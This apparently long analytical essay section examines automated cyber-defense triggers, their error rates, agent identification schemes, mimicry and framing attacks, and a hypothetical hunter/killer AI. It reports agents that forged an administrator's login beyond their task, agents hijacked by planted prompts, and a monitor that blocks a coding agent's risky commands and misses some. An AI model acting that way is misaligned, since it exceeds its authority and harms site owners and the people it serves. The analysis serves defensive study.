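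Comet's shoppers are not hostile under the working definition, whichever side wins, because none of them intends to harm Amazon. But a trigger that ignored intent and fired on any agent without the site owner's permission would treat them as intruders as soon as the owner changed its conditions. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that site owners need the power to exclude visitors to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

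The ruling gives little guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. The judges could attribute the access to a user because the assistant depended on the user's directions. In Irregular's experiment, the user only asked when the chief executive would step down, and the agents forged an administrator's login on their own. It is unclear who intentionally accessed that wiki in the CFAA's sense. Ropes & Gray note that courts might also decide differently if an agent were more autonomous or contacted a site directly from its developer's servers.

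### A tester's scope and addresses

Contracts for penetration tests often list the network addresses from which the tester will attack. The company being tested can add these addresses to its trigger as exceptions, along with the permitted targets and dates. If the tester's machine then tries leaked passwords on a permitted server on a permitted date, the trigger doesn't fire. This is cheap and needs no new technology. However, the address shows only that the traffic comes from a listed machine, not that the tester is using it, so a criminal who takes over the tester's laptop is exempt too.

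The exemption also interferes with the test, because a company that hires a tester partly to find out whether its defenses react can't tell those defenses to ignore him. In unannounced tests, only a few managers know about the contract, and the staff who handle alarms are deliberately not told. One of the managers can explain if an alarm leads to a phone call, but the explanation comes too late if the alarm has already disabled the tester's laptop.

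The person who signed the contract may not have had the authority to give permission. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security and had given them written permission, but the sheriff said the state could not authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

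### Signed requests from crawlers and agents

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets an automated visitor prove which organization runs it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the goal as letting servers verify the identity of automated clients "with confidence". Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

The scheme uses a pair of keys. The operator of a crawler or agent keeps one key secret and publishes the other in a directory at a standard address on its own website. The program signs each request with the secret key and adds a header, Signature-Agent, that gives the directory's location. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature, which can be valid only if it was made with the secret key. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the organization that sets many of the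 internet's technical standards, defines the header and the directory.

Signing requests works well against impersonation. A scanner posing as OpenAI's crawler can copy the crawler's name but can't produce OpenAI's signature. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer, Cloudflare already verifies these signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute, which leaves little time to reuse a copied one.

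A valid signature shows only that someone with the operator's key sent the request, not what the request is for or whether the site's owner permits it. Operators issue their own keys, so a criminal can register a web address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a card on which an operator also declares its program's purpose and expected request rate. A site can compare the declared rate with what it observes, but it cannot verify the purpose.

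Adoption was still at an early stage in 2026. The standards group was due to submit its main documents for approval by the end of April, but it was still revising a draft in September. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

### Agent identifiers

In a May 2026 study, Mittelsteadt and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose an agent identifier that would belong to a single agent and stay with it from site to site. Web Bot Auth, by contrast, often identifies only the organization behind an agent. The identifier would come with a description of who developed the agent, who authorized it, which model it runs on and what it may do. A registry would record which identifiers are valid and could revoke them.

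They illustrate this with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. An identity provider gives the agent a signed token that names the hospital, the employee who delegated the task, and the permitted action, which is submitting claims. The insurer checks the signature and the registry and lets the agent in. While submitting a claim, the agent also starts requesting the patient's past insurance records. The insurer blocks it and calls the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

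The request for old records would look normal from many other visitors, but this agent's token only allows it to submit claims. To notice the problem, the insurer needs both a record of what the agent did and a statement of what it was allowed to do. The insurer can't tell from the token why the agent exceeded its task. A confused agent could have made the same request without any attacker, and the hospital had to check its own logs to find the cause.

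Identifiers are further from general use than signatures. Microsoft's Entra system can identify and monitor agents within one organization, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues count dozens of incompatible frameworks and see no clear front-runner for use between organizations. Existing proposals are better at verifying who issued an identifier or who operates the agent than at verifying the agent's permissions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with healthcare and finance, where governments could build on existing rules about identifying users.

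| | Tester's listed addresses | Web Bot Auth | Agent identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The company that hires the tester | The operator, for itself | An identity provider, backed by a registry |
| What the defender checks | Address, target and date | Signature against the operator's published key | Signature, registry status and declared permissions |
| What it proves | The traffic comes from a listed machine | The sender has the operator's key | The provider issued the credential and has not revoked it |
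| Use in 2026 | Common in penetration testing | Early adoption, standard unfinished | Systems within single organizations, rival proposals between them |

### Stolen, exceeded and missing credentials

Attackers can steal signing keys and identity tokens just as they steal passwords. The registry can revoke a token, but only after someone notices the theft. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect sophisticated attackers to change identities often, so that no single identity builds up a suspicious record.

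An agent with a genuine credential can do damage while staying, or appearing to stay, within its permitted scope. The study warns that agents with legitimate permissions can gain further privileges, switch off defenses and copy data in ways that look routine until investigators reconstruct the whole sequence. Authorization can also delay the response, as it did when OpenAI's staff traced a port scan to an approved test and let it continue.

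The most common problem is a missing credential. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 21 of its 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. One company advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that agents working through a browser also have no clean way to present an identifier. A company that treated an unsigned request as a sign of hostility would therefore suspect its own customers and nearly every agent they use.

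Attackers who run their own models will mostly have no identifier either, so a missing identifier doesn't distinguish them from customers. The study suggests using a missing or invalid identifier to decide which visitors to log more closely or slow down, which seems about right for the open internet. A missing credential would be stronger evidence of an attacker on the insurer's claims system, where every legitimate agent could be required to register first.

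An identifier might have shortened the search for the owner of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but agents working with stolen credentials would have been very unlikely to present a token containing OpenAI's contact details.

Defenders can also try to identify a program without its cooperation, but the evidence may not last. Canale and Soulis's detector for company laptops recognizes some AI services only while the laptop has the service's name cached, which lasts one to five minutes after the program looks it up. The detector found an agent that connected intermittently in only about a third of scans.

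### Combining conduct with permission

In the earlier example with three patterns of conduct, a trigger on password guessing selected 50 hostile visitors and 198 benign ones, a precision of 20%. Suppose 20 of the benign visitors are on the testers' list, 78 are customers' agents whose identifiers match the accounts they are trying to open, and 100 have no credential. If the company exempts the testers and the identified agents, the trigger fires on 50 hostile visitors and 100 benign ones, and precision rises to 33%.

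If five of the criminals are using a tester's machine or a stolen identifier, the company exempts them as well. The trigger then fires on 45 hostile visitors, and precision is 31%. Exempting authorized visitors therefore helps, and theft does limited harm, but more than two thirds of the machines selected would still belong to harmless people without credentials.

One view is that a trigger with exemptions is no longer based on behavior. Two visitors who do the same thing are treated differently because of a list, and whoever maintains the list decides who is a target. Websites already treat crawlers this way. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Both kinds of crawler fetch pages and follow links. One reason for the difference is that in mid-2025 Google's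 crawler fetched about 14 pages for every reader it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700. A site has a sensible commercial reason to refuse a crawler that sends it so few readers, but that doesn't make the crawler hostile.

The other view is that authorization supplies information the behavioral approach lacks. For example, copying a database is routine if the backup program does it and suspicious if another program does. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that an ambiguous anomaly can become a strong signal when defenders can link it to a known agent or operator. Defenders still need to monitor behavior, because a hijacked agent keeps its valid identifier and only its conduct reveals the hijacking.

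The second view is more convincing for protecting a server, because the company keeps the contract, can call the tester, and can restore access if its records are wrong. The first view is stronger against a countermeasure whose defenders promise that it harms only programs that behave in a hostile way. They would also have to promise that every list and registry the trigger uses is accurate, and that the people responsible for them have the right to grant or refuse permission.

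On an unfamiliar computer, a hunter/killer AI would often have no record of which programs the owner had approved, and it would find many ordinary programs without identifiers. A rogue AI could also lack an identifier, or use a stolen one. Unless the hunter/killer could ask the owner, it would have to judge programs by their behavior.

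## Error rates and how strong a response they allow

A trigger can classify 99.9% of visitors correctly and still be wrong most of the times it fires, because attackers are rare. Suppose the company's server has grown to a million visitors a day, 100 of them hostile. If its trigger has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it fires on 99 hostile visitors and about 1,000 benign ones, so its precision is about 9%.

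In general, with base rate π, detection rate D and false positive rate F,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Keeping the other numbers fixed and changing only the false positive rate gives:

| False positive rate | Benign visitors hit per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 99% |

A precision of 99% therefore requires a false positive rate of about one in a million. Better detection hardly helps, since catching all 100 attackers instead of 99 would leave precision at 9%. A higher base rate would raise precision much more, and in a part of the network where one visitor in ten was hostile, the original trigger would have a precision of 99%.

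Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through a similar case. In a hypothetical small office, computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Several detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

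Axelsson worried that security officers would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was usually false. An automatic countermeasure would instead keep acting on every false alarm.

He also asked what an error rate counts. If the company's trigger wrongly flags 0.1% of benign *requests*, its vendor could truthfully advertise a 0.1% error rate. But if each visitor makes 50 independent requests, the trigger wrongly flags 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of benign visitors, or about 49,000 a day.

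### Combining signs

A company can lower its false positive rate by requiring several signs at once. If the signs are independent among hostile visitors and also among benign ones, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio of sign 1 × ratio of sign 2.

Here are two signs with invented frequencies:

| Sign | Hostile visitors | Benign visitors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
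| Requests administrators' pages | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Fails to log in to several different accounts | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |

The odds that a random visitor is hostile are about 1 to 10,000. If the two signs are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 40,000, so the odds that a visitor who shows both is hostile are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Among 100 hostile visitors and a million benign ones, 20 hostile visitors and 5 benign ones would show both signs. A trigger that requires both signs therefore misses 80 of the 100 hostile visitors.

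Now suppose that half of the benign visitors who fail to log in to several accounts also request administrators' pages. They might be travel firms' booking agents, each holding many customers' passwords. When the passwords expire, an agent fails at one account after another and then explores the site for another way in, much as the coding agents in Sophos' records switched tools after a block. About 500 benign visitors now show both signs, along with the same 20 hostile ones, so precision is 4%. Failed logins alone would have selected 1,000 benign visitors and 40 hostile ones, which is also 4%. Requiring both signs therefore halves the number of hostile visitors detected without improving precision. Multiplying the ratios for the two signs, as if the signs were independent, would wrongly put precision at 80%.

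Many companies combine alerts in a similar way, which they call risk-based alerting. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of the method in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranking the alerts in eight datasets. Four datasets came from their own exercises, and one came from a real company's network where they had simulated an attack. Because the attacks were staged, the researchers could label each alert as true or false. They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a random true alert above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

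Ranking alerts by the severity the rule's author assigned scored 0.72 on average. The variety score, which counts how many *different* rules fired on the same machine or address within about an hour, reached 0.87, while counting every alert, repeats included, reached 0.81 at best. This fits the reasoning behind the variety score, that a misconfigured but harmless program tends to set off one rule thousands of times, while a multi-step attack sets off several rules.

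A weighted combination of five signs scored 0.97 on the data used to tune its weights and 0.92 on datasets left out of the tuning. Those are good scores for deciding which alerts an analyst should read first. But they don't measure precision, so they don't show how many of the top-ranked alerts would be false on a network where attacks are rare. The harmless activity in the data was mostly browsing, email, file editing and administration. Harmless AI agents that try one method after another would probably produce more varied alerts, which would make variety less useful as a sign of an attack.

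The rarity of an alert can suggest an attack in one detection program's output and a false alarm in another's. In one simulated network, ranking rarer kinds of alert as more suspicious scored 0.99 on one program's alerts. It scored 0.07 on another program's alerts because it put nearly all the false ones on top. The attack had produced about a third of the second program's alerts, so the attacker's alerts were the common ones.

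### When to act

How much precision is enough depends on the countermeasure. Let p be the probability that a visitor is hostile, given everything the company has observed. Let H be the harm of acting against a benign visitor, and B the loss avoided by acting against a hostile one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)H and an expected benefit of pB. The company should act when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

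p > H / (H + B).

Suppose that an attacker whom nobody stops costs the company $10,000 on average. In the table below, the invented amounts for each response count only what it adds to the milder ones above it:

| Response | H, harm to a benign visitor | B, loss avoided | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed logging | $0.001 | $100 | 0.001% |
| Slowing the visitor down | $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
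| Blocking the visitor | $50 | $8,000 | 0.6% |
| Disabling the visitor's machine | $20,000 | $500 | 97.6% |

A random visitor is hostile with probability 0.01%, so the company should log everyone and slow nobody down without further evidence. If the trigger fires on a visitor, the probability of hostility rises to 9%. That easily justifies blocking the visitor, even though ten of every eleven blocked visitors are harmless, but it is far too low to justify disabling the visitor's machine. Disabling machines would be justified only if the trigger fired on at most two or three benign visitors a day along with the 99 hostile ones.

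The threshold for disabling a machine is high because doing so wrongly causes far more harm, and doing so correctly achieves little once the company has blocked the attacker. If the machine belongs to a hospital and the harm is a million dollars, the threshold rises to 99.95%, and the company usually doesn't know whose machine it is.

The company would not pay for that harm unless someone sued it. If it counted only its own costs, H for a stranger's laptop would be close to zero, and following the rule would mean disabling almost anyone. The rule therefore depends on the decider's willingness to count other people's losses.

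A trigger can also meet the table's 97.6% threshold on average while firing on some visitors who fall below it, because precision is an average over all firings. The decision rule applies to each visitor separately. Suppose a trigger fires on 100 visitors, 90 of whom are certainly hostile and ten of whom are each hostile with probability 90%. On average it is right 99 times in 100, but the company should not disable the machines of the ten doubtful visitors, since each is below the threshold.

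### Blocking an action without judging its author

Behavioral triggers are most convincing when the company doesn't need to know p at all, because it forbids an action to every visitor.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system built on this idea. Claude Code, a coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command that could do damage. In auto mode, a separate model decides instead. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: it is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it with planted instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Only the hijacked agent is clearly hostile by the working definition, but Anthropic's response in all four cases is to block the action.

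The checking model is given the user's request and the commands the agent tries to run. It isn't given the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. A quick first pass blocks when in doubt, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the second pass cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through more of the dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overeager behavior.

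Anthropic collected those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. The article doesn't explain how Anthropic confirmed that the blocked commands among the 10,000 were harmless.

These error rates are tolerable because a wrong block does little harm. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way with one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the blocks would be correct, but the filter would still be well worth having.

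In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Because the user is present, the agent can request confirmation.

The case for blocking a visitor does not justify disabling its machine. If the company blocks a benign visitor by mistake, the visitor loses only access to the company's server, which the company was free to refuse. Disabling the machine destroys someone else's property and stops everything else the machine was doing. The company would therefore need to know whether the visitor was hostile before disabling its machine, whereas the blocking rule let it block visitors without knowing.

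B can fairly include the losses of future victims, since a blocked attacker may attack somebody else. This can raise B considerably if the attacker depends on that one machine, but attackers often work from rented or hijacked machines and can move to another one quickly.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to speed up nearly every phase of an attack, and warn that defenses relying on human analysis may stop working. They cite the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 copied data out four times as fast as a year earlier.

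*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system of the same name, which monitors the AI agents on employees' laptops. The system found hundreds of passwords and other credentials that had left the company's network through agents, but by the time it raised the alarm, they were often already exposed. Uber therefore added a simple check that looks for text resembling a credential and blocks the prompt before the agent receives it. Of the 212 suspected credentials the check flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%.

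Careful investigation can be too slow to prevent such losses. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) presents an AI agent that searches customers' records for attacks that other tools have missed. It forms hypotheses, looks for evidence for and against them, and takes a median of 28 minutes per incident. In the misdirected test, fifteen systems installed the malicious Python package within about an hour.

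The benefit of early action also accumulates, because an attacker who has to try many times gives the defender many chances to catch them. Suppose an intruder needs 20 attempts to get through a network. If the defense has a 5% chance of catching each attempt, the intruder gets through unnoticed 36% of the time. At 10% per attempt, that falls to 12%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modeling in which modest improvements in detection can likewise sharply reduce attackers' success.

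These are good reasons to respond quickly, but they favor blocking over disabling, because the company can reverse a block later. Speed makes disabling harder to justify, because the company would be doing something it can't undo when it has the least evidence. A possible exception is when the defender knows that the attacker's machine holds the only copy of the stolen data. Destroying that copy quickly might prevent the sale, which no block on the server could do.

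Having a person confirm each strike becomes a weaker safeguard as people get used to approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. Someone who confirms one strike a month would presumably pay more attention than someone who answers requests all day, so the safeguard depends on the trigger firing rarely.

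### Error rates in the field

Several companies have published results for automated detection since 2025, and each had a different way of deciding which alerts were correct.

Analysts at Uber reviewed ADR's alerts and judged 34% to be true, 49% to be false, and 17% to be true but not malicious. The company's own security testers had caused most of that last group. The most common true alerts were for exposed credentials, and the exposures Uber describes were inadvertent. Under the working definition, hostile actors therefore caused fewer than 34% of the alerts, perhaps far fewer.

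Microsoft's investigating agent did better. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and confirmed 80.1% of them. Only 208 of the tens of thousands of organizations with the product supplied grades, and they may differ from the rest. Customers can also be mistaken about an intruder, as Hugging Face's experience showed. The agent starts from incidents that other software has already ranked as important, so its base rate of real attacks is much higher than a public server's. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, reports that precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about an attacker's first entry, the stage at which an automatic defense would be most desirable.

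Microsoft sets a stricter standard for automatic containment. Its Defender software is supposed to act only when a detector's precision on production data is at least 99%. Microsoft judges which detections were correct using machine learning, evidence from several kinds of systems, and expert-led classification. The machine learning could make the same mistakes as the detector.

One such action is to isolate a laptop that an attacker seems to have taken over. According to Microsoft, the laptop loses its outside network connections but can still reach required security services and any others the customer exempts. Microsoft demands 99% precision before cutting off a machine on its own customer's network, even though the customer can reconnect it. A defense that permanently disables a stranger's machine should meet a much higher standard.

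*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests an AI agent that investigates security alerts, using 794 cases with known answers. The agent recognized 97.1% of the 475 real attacks and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases. False alarms were most common for suspected password guessing, where the agent caught 99.3% of the real attacks but cleared only 61% of the harmless cases. Its overall precision, the share of flagged cases that were real attacks, was about 84%, but only because most of the test cases were attacks. At the same error rates, precision would be under 4% if one case in 100 were an attack.

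| System | Result | Who decided what was true |
|---|---|---|
| ADR at Uber | 34% of alerts true, 17% true but not malicious | The company's analysts |
| Microsoft's investigating agent | 80.1% precision | Customers who chose to grade alerts |
| Microsoft's automatic containment | At least 99% precision required | Machine learning, correlated evidence and experts |
| *SIR-Bench* agent | 97.1% of attacks caught, 27% of harmless cases flagged | The benchmark's known answers |
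| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.4% of harmless commands blocked, 17% of overeager ones missed | Employees' refusals and later flags, for the misses |

Analysts and customers judged whether an alert was useful to the protected organization, and hardly anyone had to establish what the person behind the visitor wanted. So none of these figures measures how often a defense would strike harmless strangers.

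### Why test results fail to transfer

Benchmarks can understate how often a system raises false alarms in daily use. In a test with 302 tasks, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. After Uber deployed it widely, about half its alerts were false.

A detector that raises no false alarms in 260 harmless cases could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. ADR handles more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would mean over 100 false alarms daily. To show that a rate is below one in a million, a test needs about three million harmless cases without a false alarm.

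The harmless cases in a test also have to resemble real ones. Li and colleagues at Uber explain that most false alarms came from complicated sessions, such as an agent analyzing a large collection of code, and that the benchmark was not meant to match the mix of cases in daily use. Axelsson noticed a similar weakness in tests from the 1990s. When the testers introduced new attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless behavior.

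Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, gave the best-known account of why such results so often fail to carry over from research to practice. They studied systems that use machine learning to model normal network traffic and flag departures from it. They argued that machine learning is good at recognizing things similar to its examples, but these systems have to find attacks unlike anything they have seen. Normal traffic is also far more varied than researchers tend to assume. Even within one network, the mix of programs and the volume of data can change greatly from hour to hour, and two networks may have little in common.

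They also described a semantic gap between detecting unusual activity and telling the operator whether it is harmful. Whether it is harmful depends partly on local policy, since one site may forbid file sharing that another encourages. Errors are also more serious than in most uses of machine learning. A wrong book recommendation does a shop little harm, but an analyst has to spend time on every false alarm. Realistic public data are scarce because network records contain private information, so researchers test on simulated or outdated traffic.

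Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and examining by hand what it gets right and wrong on real traffic. Uber's credential check fits that advice well because it looks only for text that resembles a secret. Its precision was 97.2% in real use. The broad monitor's precision was roughly half that, even counting the harmless testers as correct alerts.

The company could follow the same advice by running its trigger for a while without any countermeasure. With a million visitors a day, it would have three million cases in three days. A trigger accurate enough to justify disabling machines would fire about 300 times in that time, and someone would have to find out who had sent each of those visitors and why. At Hugging Face, that question went unanswered for one intruder until OpenAI came forward. The measured false positive rate would also go out of date. A rate measured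 in August 2026 would not have covered the automated browsers that appeared on the telecom carrier's sites in September.

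## Faked triggers and defenses that meet their own definition

Attackers who learn what sets off a trigger can stop doing it, or get someone else's machine to do it. A precise rule is easier for software to apply, but it also makes the trigger easier for attackers to avoid or fake.

### Staying outside the definition

In a mimicry attack, an intruder does harm using only behavior that a detector accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on pH, a program that records the short sequences of system calls a computer's software normally makes and flags unfamiliar ones. They rewrote an existing attack so that it still worked but pH no longer detected it.

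Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, which is realistic for any widely used product. They warned that a detector's success may "lead to its own downfall", because people who write attack software will start adding ways to evade it.

Mimicry also restricts the attacker, because he may not be able to achieve his goal using only accepted behavior. A detector with a stricter description of normal behavior leaves him less freedom but also raises more false alarms.

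When attackers adapt, precision falls along with the detection rate. In the earlier example with a million visitors a day, the trigger fired on 99 hostile visitors and about 1,000 benign ones. Suppose 80 of those attackers learn the rule and avoid setting off the trigger. It still fires on the 1,000 benign visitors, who have no reason to learn the rule, and precision falls from 9% to 2%.

Keeping the rule secret would slow the attackers. It would also prevent honest visitors from learning what to avoid, which is hard to justify if the penalty is a disabled machine.

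### Framing someone else

Every packet on the internet carries a sender's address. The sending machine fills it in, so it can use another machine's address, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. In October 2024, an attacker used false addresses against the Tor network, in which volunteers' computers, called relays, pass traffic along to hide where it came from. The attacker sent port scans that appeared to come from relays. The scans set off automated complaints to internet providers, and some relays went offline as a result, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*.

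The complaints began on October 20. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that GreyNoise and others helped trace the forged packets, and that the source was offline by November 7. The attack had no effect on Tor's users. The Tor Project's *Arti, Rdsys, Tor network health* (2024) describes a few temporary outages and a lot of unnecessary stress for relay operators. The damage stayed small because the scans led to complaints and, at worst, temporary disconnections.

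Suppose instead that the company uses its scoring rule to disable any machine that reaches 20 points. The university's research scanner has just visited, so the machine it runs on has 5 points. A criminal who has taken over that machine knows about one of the company's decoys and requests it once, which raises the machine's score to 55. The defense then breaks into the machine and overwrites its disk. The university loses its survey data and anything else stored there, and the criminal can switch to another hijacked machine.

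The company's log would support the decision, because a scan followed by a visit to a decoy looks like an attack, and the request really did come from the university's machine. The machine also met the working definition of hostile at that moment, because it was acting for a criminal. The trigger therefore fired correctly, and its vendor would count this as a success. A trigger with 99% precision can still do more than 1% of its damage to innocent people.

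If the criminal had only forged the university's address, the university's machine would have done nothing. The company can rule out most such forgeries by waiting for a completed connection, because the server's replies go to the real owner of the address, but this doesn't help against hijacking. A good test record doesn't help against forgery or hijacking, because a trigger that fired on one harmless visitor in a million last month could fire this month on as many as a criminal chooses to frame.

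Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described the same danger between countries. Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) reports his account of a program under development that would strike back at attackers without staff oversight. He imagined someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, and then "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) adds that he feared the country hit by mistake might retaliate.

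An attacker may also be able to use the defender's own software. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) found that material a defensive AI agent inspects can turn the agent against its user.

### Attribution in a RAND exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different players, 50 in all. About a third were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

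In the first round, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

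The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The attack was the same in every row, so a rule based only on the attackers' conduct would have required the same response to all three. Anyone who could make the attack look as if it came from China might have pushed the United States toward war with a country whose help it needed.

These are opinions from two-hour discussions, and the exercise did not test whether any of the responses would work. All four groups wanted to counterattack the AI agents but were still unsure how, even after they knew who was responsible. Players also asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, which would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026.

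### Defenders that act like attackers

Like a hunter/killer AI, any defense that disables other people's machines may have to scan them, break in and take control, and it may also deceive visitors with decoys. BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, did most of these things. It looked for routers, cameras and similar devices in botnets (networks of hijacked machines, each controlled by one operator) and tried to disable them permanently.

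According to *BrickerBot only attacks compromised devices*, by the security company Radware, BrickerBot waited for connections on ports that infected devices commonly try. When one arrived, it sent 190 probes to 22 ports at the source address, then tried up to 90 times to destroy the device. Radware writes that owners of clean devices had no reason to fear BrickerBot, but its own researchers triggered it by opening a single connection. Within seconds, BrickerBot began attacking a decoy that shared their internet connection.

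Radware found 223 machines running BrickerBot. Nearly all had outdated software, and some had names identifying them as hacked routers, so BrickerBot, like the botnets it fought, was apparently using other people's devices. A conduct rule that covered those botnets would almost certainly have covered BrickerBot too.

The Welchia worm of August 2003 was designed to be less destructive. It entered computers through the same Windows flaw as an earlier worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and looked for more computers to enter. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that it disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, so travelers had to check in manually, and interfered with Kentucky's computers for Medicaid and food stamps. It also brought web services on 50,000 Navy and Marine Corps computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's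 *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been testing the patch before installing it, but Welchia tried to install it without the Navy's approval.

Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, consider Welchia more disruptive than Blaster and blame the disruption on its faulty scanner, which flooded networks with traffic. They doubt that Welchia was benevolent, because it left a back door on the computers it entered, and they think it installed the patch to keep competitors out. Attackers commonly close the hole they came through for this reason, so repairing a machine isn't proof of good intentions.

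Even a protective worm released in good faith would probably arrive too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable computers and released an equally fast protective worm once 30 of them were infected. In the median run, the protective worm saved less than 3% of the computers. Releasing it earlier would require a more sensitive trigger, but the best detectors they knew of already raised a false alarm about once a day, and a false alarm that released a worm could be catastrophic.

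### What a court order adds

The FBI has also changed people's machines without asking the owners. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had hijacked thousands of home and office routers and altered their DNS settings, which determine where a router looks up the addresses of websites. This let the GRU send selected users to fake versions of sites such as Microsoft's email service and steal their passwords. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, published in April 2026, describes the FBI's response, Operation Masquerade. With a court's permission, the FBI sent commands to the affected routers in the United States. The commands collected evidence, restored the DNS settings and blocked the method the GRU had used to get in.

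The owners had no prior knowledge of this, as iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* points out. From a router's records alone, both the GRU and the FBI would look like outsiders who changed its settings without the owner's permission. The differences lie mostly elsewhere:

| | Welchia | BrickerBot | Operation Masquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it selected machines | They had a certain Windows flaw | They connected to it | Investigators had evidence that the GRU had hijacked them |
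| Who gave permission | Nobody | Nobody | A US court |
| What it did | Removed Blaster, tried to install a patch, left a back door | Tried to destroy the device | Restored settings and blocked the GRU |
| Whether owners could reverse it | Only by cleaning the computer | Often not | Yes, with a factory reset |

The FBI also tested its commands on the affected router models beforehand and worked with internet providers to notify the owners. Some of this restraint would be visible in what the commands did, since they didn't spread between routers or interfere with normal use. But a careful spy would avoid disruption too. The FBI differed from the GRU in its permission and purpose, and a router's owner would have to learn about both from someone else.

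In November 2026, US authorities used warrants in a similar operation against Gootloader, malware whose operators sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the authorities removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hijacked websites, and seized domain names the criminals used. Foreign partners took part, and a nonprofit helped notify victims.

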